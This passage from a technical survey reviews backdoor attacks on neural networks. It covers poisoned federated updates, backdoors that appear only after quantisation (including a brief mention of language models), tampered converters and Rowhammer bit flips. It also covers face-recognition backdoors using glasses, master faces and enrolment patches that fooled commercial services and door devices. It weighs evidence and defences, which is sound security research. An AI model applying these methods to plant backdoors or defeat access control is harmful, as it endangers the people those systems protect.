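In their attack, the malicious devices train with a penalty for moving far from the shared model instead of scaling their updates. The penalty makes their updates resemble honest ones. Another term in the training objective makes the network represent an image with the trigger very differently from the same image without it. The network classified hair colour, and the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, which the researchers added to portraits with an image-editing model. The goal was for the network to classify anyone wearing sunglasses as having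 black hair.

Herath and colleagues tested five ways for the server to combine updates. Trimmed Mean drops the most extreme values of each weight before averaging, and MultiKrum keeps only the updates closest to the others. FLAME and FilterFL are designed specifically to filter out backdoors. The results below are for ResNet-18, a common image network.

| Server's method | Clean accuracy, honest devices only | Clean accuracy, under new attack | Attack success, simple attack | Attack success, new attack |
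|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.0% | 84.5% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Trimmed Mean | 85.5% | 85.1% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| MultiKrum | 87.5% | 79.5% | 52.1% | 84.5% |
| FLAME | 85.7% | 83.7% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| FilterFL | 85.9% | 82.6% | 62.1% | 87.8% |

MultiKrum held back the simple attack but not the new one. However, clean accuracy was 8 points lower than with honest devices alone, and the server's operator might notice the drop. FLAME worked best in this experiment but failed in a second one on traffic signs, where the trigger was a small blue hat above a stop sign. The attack in that experiment succeeded at least 90% of the time against all five methods.

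The simple attack in the table did not use scaling either, so the results do not show how these methods perform against model replacement. Herath and colleagues chose triggers that a person could reproduce with real objects, but they tested them only as edited images.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Many small devices lack the memory for a full-size model, and some cannot do arithmetic with decimal fractions. Developers therefore quantise the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. A typical converter divides each 32-bit weight by a scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number between −128 and 127, which fits in 8 bits.

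Rounding a model's numbers to make it smaller discards information. In an example from Ma and colleagues, 10.8 and 11.2 both become 11. Many different full-precision models therefore turn into the same small model, so an attacker can look for one that behaves well until someone rounds it.

Ma and colleagues first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor. They then retrained it to label images correctly even when the trigger was present, but let each weight move only within the range that rounds to the same whole number. For example, a weight whose scaled value was 11.0 could end up anywhere between 10.5 and 11.5. Together, these small changes across the network were enough to cancel the backdoor. Conversion restores the backdoor because it rounds the weights to the same whole numbers as it would have before the retraining.

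They demonstrated this with two commercial tools for putting models on phones and small devices, Google's TensorFlow Lite and a test version of Facebook's PyTorch Mobile. The attacker has to train or publish the full-precision model and know how the victim will convert it, which is realistic because both tools are public. In the main TensorFlow Lite experiment, which covered nine combinations of network and dataset, the trigger worked on at most 1.04% of images before conversion and at least 98.79% afterwards. For one traffic sign model, conversion raised attack success from 0.25% to 99.84%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 98.67% to 98.68%.

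This was a dataset test, with a white square added to stored images as the trigger, but the conversion software was a real product. Google's team confirmed to Ma and colleagues that it could not fix the problem by adjusting TensorFlow Lite, because the cause lies in the general design of quantisation after training.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated an earlier attack of this kind by Hong and colleagues, with a success rate above 90% once the weights were reduced to 8 bits.

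Checking the full-precision model cannot detect such an attack, because the backdoor does not work in that model. Checking the converted model is better but harder. Neural Cleanse flagged only four of the nine converted models. The method also needs information about the model's internal calculations that a TensorFlow Lite file does not readily provide, and the converted model took about six seconds to process each image on the researchers' PC. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that the great majority of studies of backdoor defences test only full-precision models, although phones and other small devices routinely run quantised ones.

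Ma and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion. The noise pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, so the converted model no longer has exactly the weights the attacker prepared. Chen and colleagues describe dormant backdoors as fragile because a minor change to the quantisation method can disable them.

The effect also varies with the type of model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found it weak in M2M100, a translation model. Where the attack worked, it lowered scores on standard language tests, a drop that a strict check might catch. The paper concludes that developers should test the model in the form they will deploy.

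Chen and colleagues avoid the fragility by attacking the conversion tool itself. A converter can round 10.8 down to 10 or up to 11. Their tampered version rounds some weights in the direction that strengthens the response to a trigger, and others in the direction that preserves accuracy. It works with the small set of sample data that users normally supply for conversion. On VGG-16, another common image network, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by 0.8%. A preliminary experiment suggests such tampering is easier with 4-bit weights than with 8-bit ones, because coarser rounding leaves more room to alter the model.

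The original model is clean, so the user has to trust the conversion tool. Converting the model again with independent software and comparing the weights might reveal a difference, but that would not prove tampering, because some legitimate converters also select rounding directions to improve accuracy. To show that attackers can gain this kind of access, Chen and colleagues cite a campaign against users of the programming language Python that compromised more than 170,000 people, and an intern at ByteDance who allegedly put malicious code into the company's AI training system in 2024. They do not report that either incident produced a model with a trigger.

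### Replaced model files and updates

Once the model is on the device, an attacker can replace the model file without having taken part in training. This requires write access to the device's storage, control of the update server, or a way to get users to install an altered app. *DeepPayload* demonstrated the attack on Android apps.

The usual protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer signs each model file with a secret key, and the device rejects any file whose signature does not match. This stops someone who alters the file on its way to the device. It doesn't help if the backdoor was in the model before the manufacturer signed it, or if the attacker has stolen the key. The device has to check the model file as well as the program that loads it, since a signed program could otherwise load an altered model.

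### Flipped bits in memory

A signature check covers the file, but the device runs a copy of the model in its main memory, where each bit is stored as a tiny electric charge. A program that repeatedly reads certain rows of memory can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some bits there flip from 0 to 1 or back. This fault, known as Rowhammer, lets the program change rows it has no permission to write to.

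Early backdoor designs of this type assumed that the attacker could flip any bit. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, note that two of these designs needed 84 and 12 chosen flips for one small network. In real memory only scattered cells are vulnerable, so finding that many in the right places is close to impossible. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, designed their attack around these limits and describe it as the first to run from start to finish on real hardware.

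Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of flips to one. Full-precision weights are floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fraction and a power of two. For example, 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent doubles the weight to 1.5 × 2⁰, or 1.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit would give about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and wreck the model.

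The chosen weight connects a neuron near the end of the network to the output for the attacker's target class. In the paper's example, the flip raises this weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The neuron has a value of 0.1 for an ordinary image, so its contribution to the output rises only from 0.075 to 0.15. The attacker then computes a trigger that raises the neuron's value to 10. The contribution becomes 10 × 1.5 = 15, enough for the target class to outscore the others.

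Li and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 99.6% across four image datasets, with an average loss of 0.06 percentage points in clean accuracy. The attack needs both the trigger and the flip. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone succeeded 14.26% of the time and the flip alone 10.24%, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The attacker has to compute the trigger to suit the weight, so it cannot be just any convenient object. The researchers added the trigger to images digitally.

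The hardware conditions are demanding. Li and colleagues used two desktop-class computers, one with 16 GB of Samsung DDR3 memory and the other with four 8 GB modules of Hynix DDR4. They first had to map the vulnerable memory cells, and found 22,918. The attacker also needs a copy of the model's weights and a program running on the same physical machine. Error-correcting memory, which is uncommon in consumer computers, makes the attack harder. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because many companies keep their models secret and getting a program onto the right machine may be hard.

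Other researchers have tried to relax these conditions. *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, describes an attack on models that the attacker only partly knows. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the single-flip approach to quantised models, which are more common on small devices.

Roy and colleagues reran the single-flip attack on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers and found that it is much less reliable when hammering also changes other bits. The results for VGG-16, which had a clean accuracy of 93.34% before the attack, were as follows.

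| Memory module | Share of memory pages that are vulnerable | Attack success | Clean accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

An operator would soon notice losses of this size. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Li and colleagues, because Roy and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used the same trigger size and position for both. Still, the comparison shows that a success rate calculated for exactly one changed bit may not hold on a real memory chip.

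The rival method, ROBBIN, maps all the flips that a module will produce and places the model's weights so that the flips together create a backdoor. It achieved about 90% success on all three modules. Much of that success comes from the trigger, a computed patch that covers about a tenth of the image and works partly as an adversarial example, fooling the model without any flipped bits. On a smaller network with unaltered weights, the patch alone sent 49% of images to the target class in the full-precision version and 62% in the 8-bit version.

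The flips exist only in memory, so reloading the model from storage removes them. This limits the attack but also destroys the evidence. Roy and colleagues suggest keeping models out of vulnerable memory, which reduced the attack's success to what the trigger achieves without the flips. This would exclude little of the Hynix module's memory but most of the Samsung module's.

For connected devices, the most important requirement is that the attacker must run a program on the same machine. An attacker cannot easily do this on a camera that runs only its manufacturer's software, whereas a phone runs apps from many developers. Roy and colleagues consider cloud and edge servers, where several customers share one computer. A camera that sends its pictures to such a server depends on the security of both its own memory and the server's.

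The entry points compare as follows.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Strongest kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | A way to add examples to the training set | Physical test, such as the *BadNets* stop sign, where the trainer altered only the data |
| Outsourced training | Control of the data and training | Physical test, as above |
| Downloaded model | A place to publish it, and a user who chooses it | Dataset test, including after retraining |
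| Federated learning | Control of one or more participating devices | Dataset test with simulated devices |
| Dormant backdoor before quantisation | Control of the original model, and knowledge of the converter | Dataset test with commercial conversion software |
| Tampered converter | A way to change the conversion code | Dataset test |
| Replaced model file or update | Write access to the app, storage or update server | Product test on the researchers' own copies of apps |
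| Flipped bits | Knowledge of the weights, and a program on the same machine | Dataset test with real memory modules |

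## Face recognition: backdoors trained into the model

Several of these entry points apply to face recognition. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, notes that third parties increasingly provide deep learning as a service. The effects a backdoor in such a model can have depend on how the system reaches its decision.

### How a modern system decides

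*From Detection to Correction* (2025) distinguishes two tasks. In verification, the system compares a new face with the stored images of one person, as a phone does with its owner. In identification, it searches a database of many people. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the chain of steps behind both:

1. A neural network, the detector, finds each face in the camera frame. It returns a box around the face and the coordinates of five landmarks, such as the eyes.
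2. Ordinary code aligns the face by rotating and scaling it until the eyes are at fixed positions. In the system that Le Roux and colleagues built, the left eye is 30% of the way across the picture and the right eye 70%.
3. A second network runs the liveness check.
4. A third network, the extractor, turns the aligned face into an embedding of 512 numbers.
5. Ordinary code compares this embedding with the stored ones and accepts a match if the similarity reaches a threshold.

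The usual measure in the last step is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

If each face embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the first pair as the same person and reject the second. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users.

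Most early attacks targeted a simpler design, a classifier with a fixed list of people. The classifier scores each picture against every name on the list and picks the highest, so adding an employee means retraining it. An extractor can handle people who were not in its training data, so a new employee only has to register a face.

This makes it harder to plant a backdoor that impersonates a chosen person. To attack a classifier, the attacker labels pictures of people in certain glasses as "the director", and the model learns to identify anyone wearing those glasses as the director. An extractor's training data probably doesn't include the director, so the attacker has no such label to use and must instead control which embedding the model gives to a face with the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues consider the fixed-list setting unrealistic for this reason, and the two best-known experiments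 with real objects both used it.

### Glasses as a trigger

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that the use of face recognition in payment and mobile banking apps gives attackers a motive. They also described an office that replaces badges with face recognition, where an insider slips a few pictures into the training data. They assume the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

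The researchers trained a network called DeepID to recognise 1,283 people from about 600,000 frames of YouTube videos, and counted a match only if the model's confidence was above 85%. In the first attack, they added five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training data, labelled with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the model gave new noisy copies of the photograph the false name. The often-quoted figure of 5 poisoned images among 600,000 comes from this attack, so it applies to a single photograph with faint noise, not to an accessory that anyone could wear.

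Using glasses as the trigger required more images. Chen and colleagues pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 images of various people's faces and labeled them all with the target's name. A model trained with these images gave that name to about 90% of test faces with the same sunglasses. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.8% for a model trained without the altered images. Glasses of a different design never triggered the backdoor.

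To make the poisoned images less conspicuous, the researchers also blended the glasses in at 20% strength during training and used them at full strength in the attack. With 57 poisoned images, the purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, but a large pair with black frames worked only 7.25% of the time, possibly because its thin frames cover less of the area around the eyes. With 577 images, every pair worked more than 90% of the time.

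The 57 poisoned images are less than 0.01% of the 600,000 in the data, but they would make up about a tenth of the images under the target's name, because the data contain only about 470 images per person on average. Anyone who looked through that folder would see dozens of strangers, even though blending hides the glasses.

Chen and colleagues then tested real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing a pair of sunglasses and then a pair of reading glasses. To test one friend, they poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four and up to 180 edited images. The training data therefore included no images of the test person, just as it would include none of an outside attacker.

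The results varied by person. With the sunglasses, all five photographs of two of the friends triggered the backdoor after 40 poisoned images. For the other three friends, some photographs failed even with 200. The reading glasses were less reliable, although after 80 poisoned images at least one of each friend's five photographs worked. Chen and colleagues conclude that everyone has some angle from which the attack succeeds, and call the threat severe. The test is early evidence that a real accessory can work, but five photographs per person for each pair of glasses are too few to establish a dependable success rate.

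### Seven everyday objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. They used seven objects that anyone can buy as triggers, and photographed ten volunteers with and without them, indoors and outdoors, using a Samsung phone. Of the 3,205 photographs, 2,670 include a trigger and 535 do not.

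The researchers took three networks that others had trained on faces, gave each a new final layer with ten names, and retrained the last two layers. A quarter of the training images showed volunteers wearing the trigger, all labeled with the target's name. Each volunteer served as the target in turn, and the table gives the averages.

| Trigger | Attack success, VGG16 | Attack success, DenseNet | Attack success, ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy of the three |
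|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

Models without a backdoor assigned about 10% of these pictures to the target, as expected with ten people, and had a clean accuracy of 99% to 100%.

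Wenger and colleagues report that every object except the earrings succeeded more than 90% of the time with negligible effect on clean accuracy, which is true for VGG16 but not for the other two networks. On DenseNet, the white tape succeeded only 81% of the time. On both of the other networks, the dots and tattoos lowered clean accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, which an operator used to near-perfect recognition would probably notice. The sunglasses were the best trigger overall because they worked on all three networks and barely affected recognition of ordinary pictures.

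The earrings failed because of their position. Maps of which parts of a picture influenced the VGG16 model showed that it relied on the middle of the face, even when the person wore earrings. Wenger and colleagues then edited the images to move the earrings. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with the earrings on the face, compared with 69% beside it. Moving sunglasses and bandanas off the face also lowered their success rates, to 81% and 72%. The earrings' position probably explains the loss of clean accuracy as well. If the earrings barely affect the model, training on the poisoned images is like training on ordinary pictures of ten people who are all labelled with the same name.

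An attacker can also avoid accessories altogether. *FaceHack* (2020) proposes using characteristics of the face itself as triggers, such as a customised smile.

Wenger and colleagues conclude that physical backdoors are "a realistic threat", and their photographs partly support this. Ordinary objects worked as triggers in varied surroundings, and the sunglasses and bandana still worked when the researchers blurred or compressed the test pictures or added noise. Four existing defences also largely failed to detect the triggers.

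The study is weaker evidence about deployed systems. The same ten volunteers appear in the training and test photographs, so the models had already learned from pictures of the test people wearing the object. An outside attacker would not have this advantage, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it matters. The models also chose among ten names, and the test left out the liveness check.

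The attacker also needs considerable access. Wenger and colleagues found that a reliable backdoor required poisoning 15–25% of the training data. For a set of a million images, that means at least 150,000 pictures with false labels. They also tested a weaker attacker, who controls the pictures of 10 people out of 75 and poisons a quarter of those pictures. The target was one of the other 65 people, all public figures. The sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, the bandana and both tattoos at least 97%, the dots 85% and the tape 68%. In another test, the researchers poisoned the data with digitally added sunglasses and bandanas, and real ones then triggered the backdoor. An attacker may therefore not have to photograph anyone in advance.

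*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls attacks that manipulate training data "far from feasible", because attackers often do not know the system. This objection to the two studies is only partly convincing, since neither attacker needs to know the model's design or weights. Getting pictures into the training set is the harder part for an outsider, but not for a company that supplies the data or the finished model. The paper also promotes a competing attack that leaves training untouched, so stressing the difficulty of manipulating training data helps its case. Wenger and colleagues' photographs of volunteers suggest that common objects make good triggers once an attacker can tamper with training, but they do not show how often attackers can do so.

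### A face that matches everyone

In the attacks on classifiers, the attacker chooses one victim before training. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack without this restriction. The trigger is the attacker's own face, which the system accepts as any registered user, including people who register after the attack.

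The system they attacked is a Siamese network that compares embeddings with trained layers instead of cosine similarity. It passes two pictures through identical copies of an extractor to get the embeddings φ(X) and φ(Y), then takes the absolute difference |φᵢ(X) − φᵢ(Y)| for each of their 1,792 numbers. Two trained layers turn these differences into a probability that the pictures show the same person, and anything above 0.5 counts as a match.

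The model is trained on pairs of pictures labelled "same" or "different". To plant the backdoor, Guo and colleagues took a small share of the pairs, replaced one picture in each with a picture of the attacker, and labelled the pair "same". Only the last two layers changed during training, so the backdoor is in the part that compares faces.

Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn, with ten pictures for training and three others, from different cameras, for testing. They compared the test pictures with 5,749 people who had not appeared in training, taken from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of face photographs. The ranges in the table cover the three attackers and, for single attempts, each of their pictures.

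| Share of poisoned pairs | Attack success, one attempt | Attack success, three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56.1–79.3% | 83.8–86.2% |
| 2% | 81.8–97.3% | 94.7–98.7% |
| 3% | 85.1–98.2% | 98.9–99.1% |

The lowest results came from a picture taken from the side, because most of the training pictures showed the face from the front. Clean accuracy was 94.5% for the network without a backdoor and 93.1% to 94.4% for the backdoored ones, so the backdoor would be hard to notice. But even the network without a backdoor got about one pair in eighteen wrong, which is too inaccurate for a payment app. The attacker also needs full control of training, which a cloud company that trains models for customers would have.

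A master key is much harder to build into a system that uses cosine similarity, because the comparison is a fixed formula with no weights to alter. The attacker's embedding would have to be close to everyone else's at once, and geometry limits this. Suppose the embeddings of n registered people are all at right angles to one another. For any embedding, the squares of its cosine similarities to these n embeddings add up to at most 1. If it has the same similarity s to each of them, then

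n · s² ≤ 1, so s ≤ 1/√n

With a threshold of 0.3, n can be at most 11, so one face could match up to 11 people, however large the database is. Real embeddings are not spread so evenly, and an attacker can try to exploit places where many people's embeddings lie close together.

Le Roux and colleagues tried to build such a backdoor, which they call a master face, into five modern extractors. Their trigger is a pattern that could go on any face. In one method, they added the pattern to training pictures and shuffled the names. In another, they changed the training objective to pull the embeddings of faces with the pattern towards those of ordinary faces. The attack matched at most 15.2% of other people's faces, and it worked best on the models that were worst at ordinary face recognition.

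A rate of 15.2% would still be serious for identification. A door system that checks a face against the whole staff list opens on a single match, so even a much lower rate could let an attacker into a large company. A payment app compares the face only with the account holder's, so the attacker would usually fail. The master key's high success rates apply to networks with a trained comparison step, not to face recognition in general.

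These attempts failed, but in the models trained on shuffled names, any two people wearing the pattern matched each other 95.5% to 100% of the time. Le Roux and colleagues built their main attack on this effect.

### One backdoor in a complete system

An attacker who backdoors one network in a face recognition system still has to get past the others. The trigger may stop the detector from finding the face, alignment may distort the trigger, or the liveness check may reject the face. *SoK*, which Le Roux and colleagues revised in January 2026 for a conference on secure machine learning, tests whether one backdoored network can defeat the whole system.

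The attack needs an accomplice, an insider who registers while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears the same trigger can pass as the insider. The insider can already open the door, but the backdoor lets any number of other people open it under the insider's name.

To put a backdoor in the extractor, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of many different people and gives them all one name. Training pulls pictures with the same name towards the same embedding. Because these pictures have only the trigger in common, the extractor learns to send every face with the trigger to one region of the embedding space. No real user's embedding needs to be in that region until the insider registers. Earlier work on such extractors also had to change the training objective, but Le Roux and colleagues succeeded by poisoning the data alone. They altered 5% of the images when they could use false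 names. When they kept the true names, they altered 30% and got less consistent results.

They combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors into 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 systems and tested 15 attack scenarios, each with at most one backdoored network. One scenario used no backdoor at all, only a computed pattern that the insider wears at enrolment. The test set contained 4,096 pictures of 256 people, half of them live faces and half fakes such as printed photographs. The researchers measured success by the survival rate:

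survival rate = detection × liveness × matching

Detection is the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, on faces with the trigger. Liveness is the share of detected faces that the liveness check accepts as live, and matching is the share of pairs of different people that the extractor then treats as the same person. If the three values were 95%, 80% and 90%, the survival rate would be 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 68.4%. The formula counts detection and liveness only once, so the result is best read as the attacker's chance of success after the insider has registered.

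Two of the attacks target the detector and come from *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025), an earlier paper by Le Roux and colleagues. One makes the detector find a face where there is only a pattern. The other shifts the landmarks as if the face were turned by 30 degrees, so the alignment step produces a crooked picture. The table compares how well each attack works on its own with how often it survives the chain. The survival rates mostly come from the one system, out of 20, that the researchers discuss in detail.

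| Backdoored network | Best attack success alone | Best survival rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Detector, false faces | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | 100% | 82.5% |
| Extractor | 100% | 71.3% |

All four attacks look almost perfect on their own but work less well in the chain. Shifting the landmarks worked better than attacking the extractor, the target of most earlier studies, because the later networks had not been trained on such crooked faces. In one case, an untampered liveness check accepted 97.6% of them.

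The type of trigger made a large difference. The figures for false faces, the liveness check and the extractor come from a faint wave pattern, which covers the whole face in the last two attacks. A small square of random pixels in the corner of the face did worse against the extractor, because the liveness check accepted only about 20% of the faces that carried it. Glasses had a survival rate of 52.5% in the attack on the liveness check. A trigger computed to activate a particular neuron did not survive, probably because alignment damaged it.

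An attacker at a real door could easily wear glasses, but the faint wave, which had the higher survival rate, covers the entire face and would be hard to wear. The researchers added the wave by editing the pictures before the detector received them, and the glasses were also digital, so both survival rates come from a dataset test. The 52.5% for glasses is probably a better guide to a real attack than the 82.5% for the wave.

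The backdoor may also explain only part of the attack's success. When the liveness check was backdoored, the extractor was clean. The survival rate is a product of three numbers that cannot exceed 1, so a rate of 82.5% means that the clean extractor matched at least 82.5% of the pairs. It confused different people because they shared the same wave pattern, although nobody had trained it to do so. A pattern that fools a clean extractor is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor trigger. The backdoor contributed by making the liveness check accept up to five times as many fakes.

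Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to take over a face recognition system. Their results support this well for the systems they tested, in the sense that the attack often works and an operator cannot rely on the other networks to stop it. But not every backdoor survives, since the small square in the extractor attack mostly failed.

A backdoored liveness check could help an attacker even without an insider. The attacker could hold up a photograph of the account holder with the trigger on it. The check could accept the photograph as a live face, and a clean extractor might recognise the account holder. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) studies a backdoor of this kind. The attack replaces part of the training data with pictures that contain hidden features of another face, using a technique originally meant to protect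 privacy. In tests on public datasets, the poisoned check failed to detect the chosen fakes.

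## Face recognition: backdoors planted at enrolment

An attacker can also tamper with the database of enrolled faces without changing the networks. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* introduces one such attack, the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA). An insider with the right to register a face enrols while wearing a printed patch, and anyone who later wears the same patch can pass as the insider. In the paper's example, a student enrols this way in a university's system and sells copies of the patch.

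The main attack by Le Roux and colleagues also needs an insider who enrols with a trigger, but in most versions the attacker has first put a backdoor in one of the networks. FIBA uses the networks as the manufacturer delivered them.

### Why a shared patch makes strangers match

The embeddings of two strangers normally have a low cosine similarity because the model relies on the features that distinguish them. A simplified calculation shows how a patch can change this. Suppose that the embedding of a patched face is the sum of a part t, which comes from the patch and is the same for everyone, and a part r, which comes from the rest of the face. For two strangers a and b, let r_a and r_b be at right angles to each other and to t. If t has length T and the other two parts have length R, the similarity of the patched faces is

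cos(t + r_a, t + r_b) = T² / (T² + R²)

Without a patch, T is 0 and so is the similarity. If the patch and the rest of the face contribute equally, T equals R and the similarity is 0.5. Covering the most distinctive features also reduces R. If R is half of T, the similarity is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, enough for most systems to treat the two strangers as one person. Real networks do not combine their inputs this simply, but the calculation shows why a patch works better when it covers distinctive features than when it leaves them visible.

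The researchers tested the idea on 1,000 pairs of pictures of different people by covering the same region in both. Covering the eyes and nose considerably raised the similarity the model computed between the two faces, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. Even a plain cover can therefore raise the similarity, and a patch computed for the purpose also adds a strong shared feature.

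The paper links this weakness to everyday errors. Of 73 people who had used face recognition, most of them university students, 48% said a system had mistaken them for someone else, and 81% said one had failed to recognise them. These figures are consistent with vendors' claims of more than 99% accuracy, because a person who uses a system hundreds of times will probably see it fail at least once.

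In FIBA, both the attacker and the insider wear the patch, whereas only the attacker wears an ordinary adversarial patch. An ordinary patch has to move the attacker's embedding close to that of the insider's bare face, and a patch that does this on one model often fails on another. In a comparison using patches computed on a model called MobileFace, the ordinary patch succeeded 96.8% of the time on that model and FIBA succeeded 100% of the time. On MobilenetV2, the ordinary patch succeeded only 23.6% of the time, compared with 98.1% for FIBA.

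### Six models and five commercial services

The dataset test covered six face recognition models, with five insiders and 500 pictures of other people. FIBA always succeeded on MobileFace. On the other five models, it succeeded 92% to nearly 100% of the time when the researchers computed the patch from high-quality pictures. With pictures from other collections, the lowest rate was 52%. Without patches, the models matched fewer than 2% of the pairs.

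The researchers then tested face comparison services from five companies, first with patches added to pictures by software and then with printed patches. In the physical tests, five volunteers played insiders and five others played attackers, making 25 pairs. The insiders enrolled with either an edited picture or a photograph of themselves wearing the printed patch.

| Service | Edited pictures only | Edited picture at enrolment, printed patch at login | Printed patch at both |
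|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 60% | 56% |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 24% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 16% | 8% |

These are product tests, and the results for ArcSoft and Face++ are strong evidence that the attack can work on a commercial service even when the attacker knows nothing about its model. The percentages are rough because each pair is worth 4 percentage points, so Alibaba's 60% and 56% differ by a single pair. The same ten people appear in all the pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a wider range of faces.

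*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* suggests that Huawei and Tencent may use more robust models or some method of detecting attacks. Huawei's threshold probably matters too, since the average similarity with printed patches at both steps was 0.91, just below the required 0.93. An operator who lowered the threshold slightly to turn away fewer genuine users might let in many more attackers.

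The paper also reports that the attack on ArcSoft succeeded more than 95% of the time under different lighting and more than 85% of the time at angles of up to 20 degrees. The researchers simulated these conditions by pasting the patch onto photographs of the volunteers and changing the brightness and angle with software, so the results do not show how well the attack would work at a real door with poor lighting.

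### Three access devices

The most realistic experiment used three access devices made by SenseTime, HIKVISION and MoreDian, all with liveness checks. The researchers registered five disguised insiders on each device. Five other volunteers then wore the insiders' patches and could adjust a patch up to three times. An attempt counted as a success only if the device identified the attacker as the insider whose patch they wore. The devices are advertised as recognising people in face masks, so the volunteers also tried the attack while wearing masks.

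| Device | Patch only | Patch and face mask |
|---|---|---|
| D-1 | 13 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| D-2 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| D-3 | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For D-1, the paper prints "42.00(13/25)", but 13 out of 25 is 52%. No whole number of pairs out of 25 gives 42%, so the percentage must be wrong, and the count could be wrong too. The paper also gives two different lists matching devices to companies, so these results are not a reliable basis for ranking the three manufacturers.

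The face mask helps the attacker by covering most of what was still visible of their own face. As the calculation suggests, this shrinks R, so the patch determines the result. The masks alone cannot explain the perfect scores, because the device had to identify the right insider out of five each time.

The liveness checks did not stop the attack on any device, which is unsurprising because a living person stood in front of the camera. On D-1 and D-3 the attack often failed without a face mask, but the results do not show whether the liveness check or the face matcher caused these failures.

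### What the attack requires, and how to prevent it

FIBA needs a willing insider, who takes a considerable risk. The system admits every attacker under the insider's name, and if it keeps the enrolment photograph, the patch is visible in it. Anyone investigating a suspicious entry would therefore question the insider first. The attack suits an insider who expects no investigation, or who will have left before one begins.

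The attack also needs an enrolment that nobody watches closely. For *UniID*, a study of a related attack, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked 52 users of face authentication how they had enrolled. About 23% had uploaded a photograph, 48% had been photographed on the spot, and 29% had done both. About 85% said nobody had supervised them. This supports the assumption that enrolment is poorly supervised in ordinary offices and campuses, but the survey did not single out sites with strict security, where a guard might well notice a patch on someone's face.

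*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* advises vendors to check the quality of enrolment pictures, run a liveness check during live enrolment, and look for patches at that stage. At login, it recommends a second factor such as a PIN, monitoring for unusual attempts, and asking people to take off face masks. The researchers sent their findings and advice to the affected vendors.

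Asking people to remove their masks takes little effort, and it would have stopped many of the attacks on D-1 and D-3. It would not have helped on D-2, where the patch alone always worked. Supervised enrolment addresses the cause more directly, since the attack cannot begin until the system has stored a disguised face. A PIN would stop a stranger who has only bought a patch, but the insider could sell the PIN as well.

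The researchers also tried to make a model resistant to the attack by retraining it to tell faces apart even when all of them carried the same disturbance. At first, the similarity between patched faces fell. As training continued, accuracy on ordinary faces declined and the similarity rose again, until the model could no longer reliably tell faces apart, patched or not. One failed trial does not rule out a better method, but it fits the researchers' explanation that the models rely on a few small regions of the face for much of their accuracy.

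### Accomplices without a disguise

A visible patch at the door may attract attention, so in UniID only the insider wears one, and only at enrolment. The patch moves the insider's stored embedding towards the average of the accomplices' embeddings, so that all of them fall within the threshold. The accomplices and the insider can then all log in without a patch.

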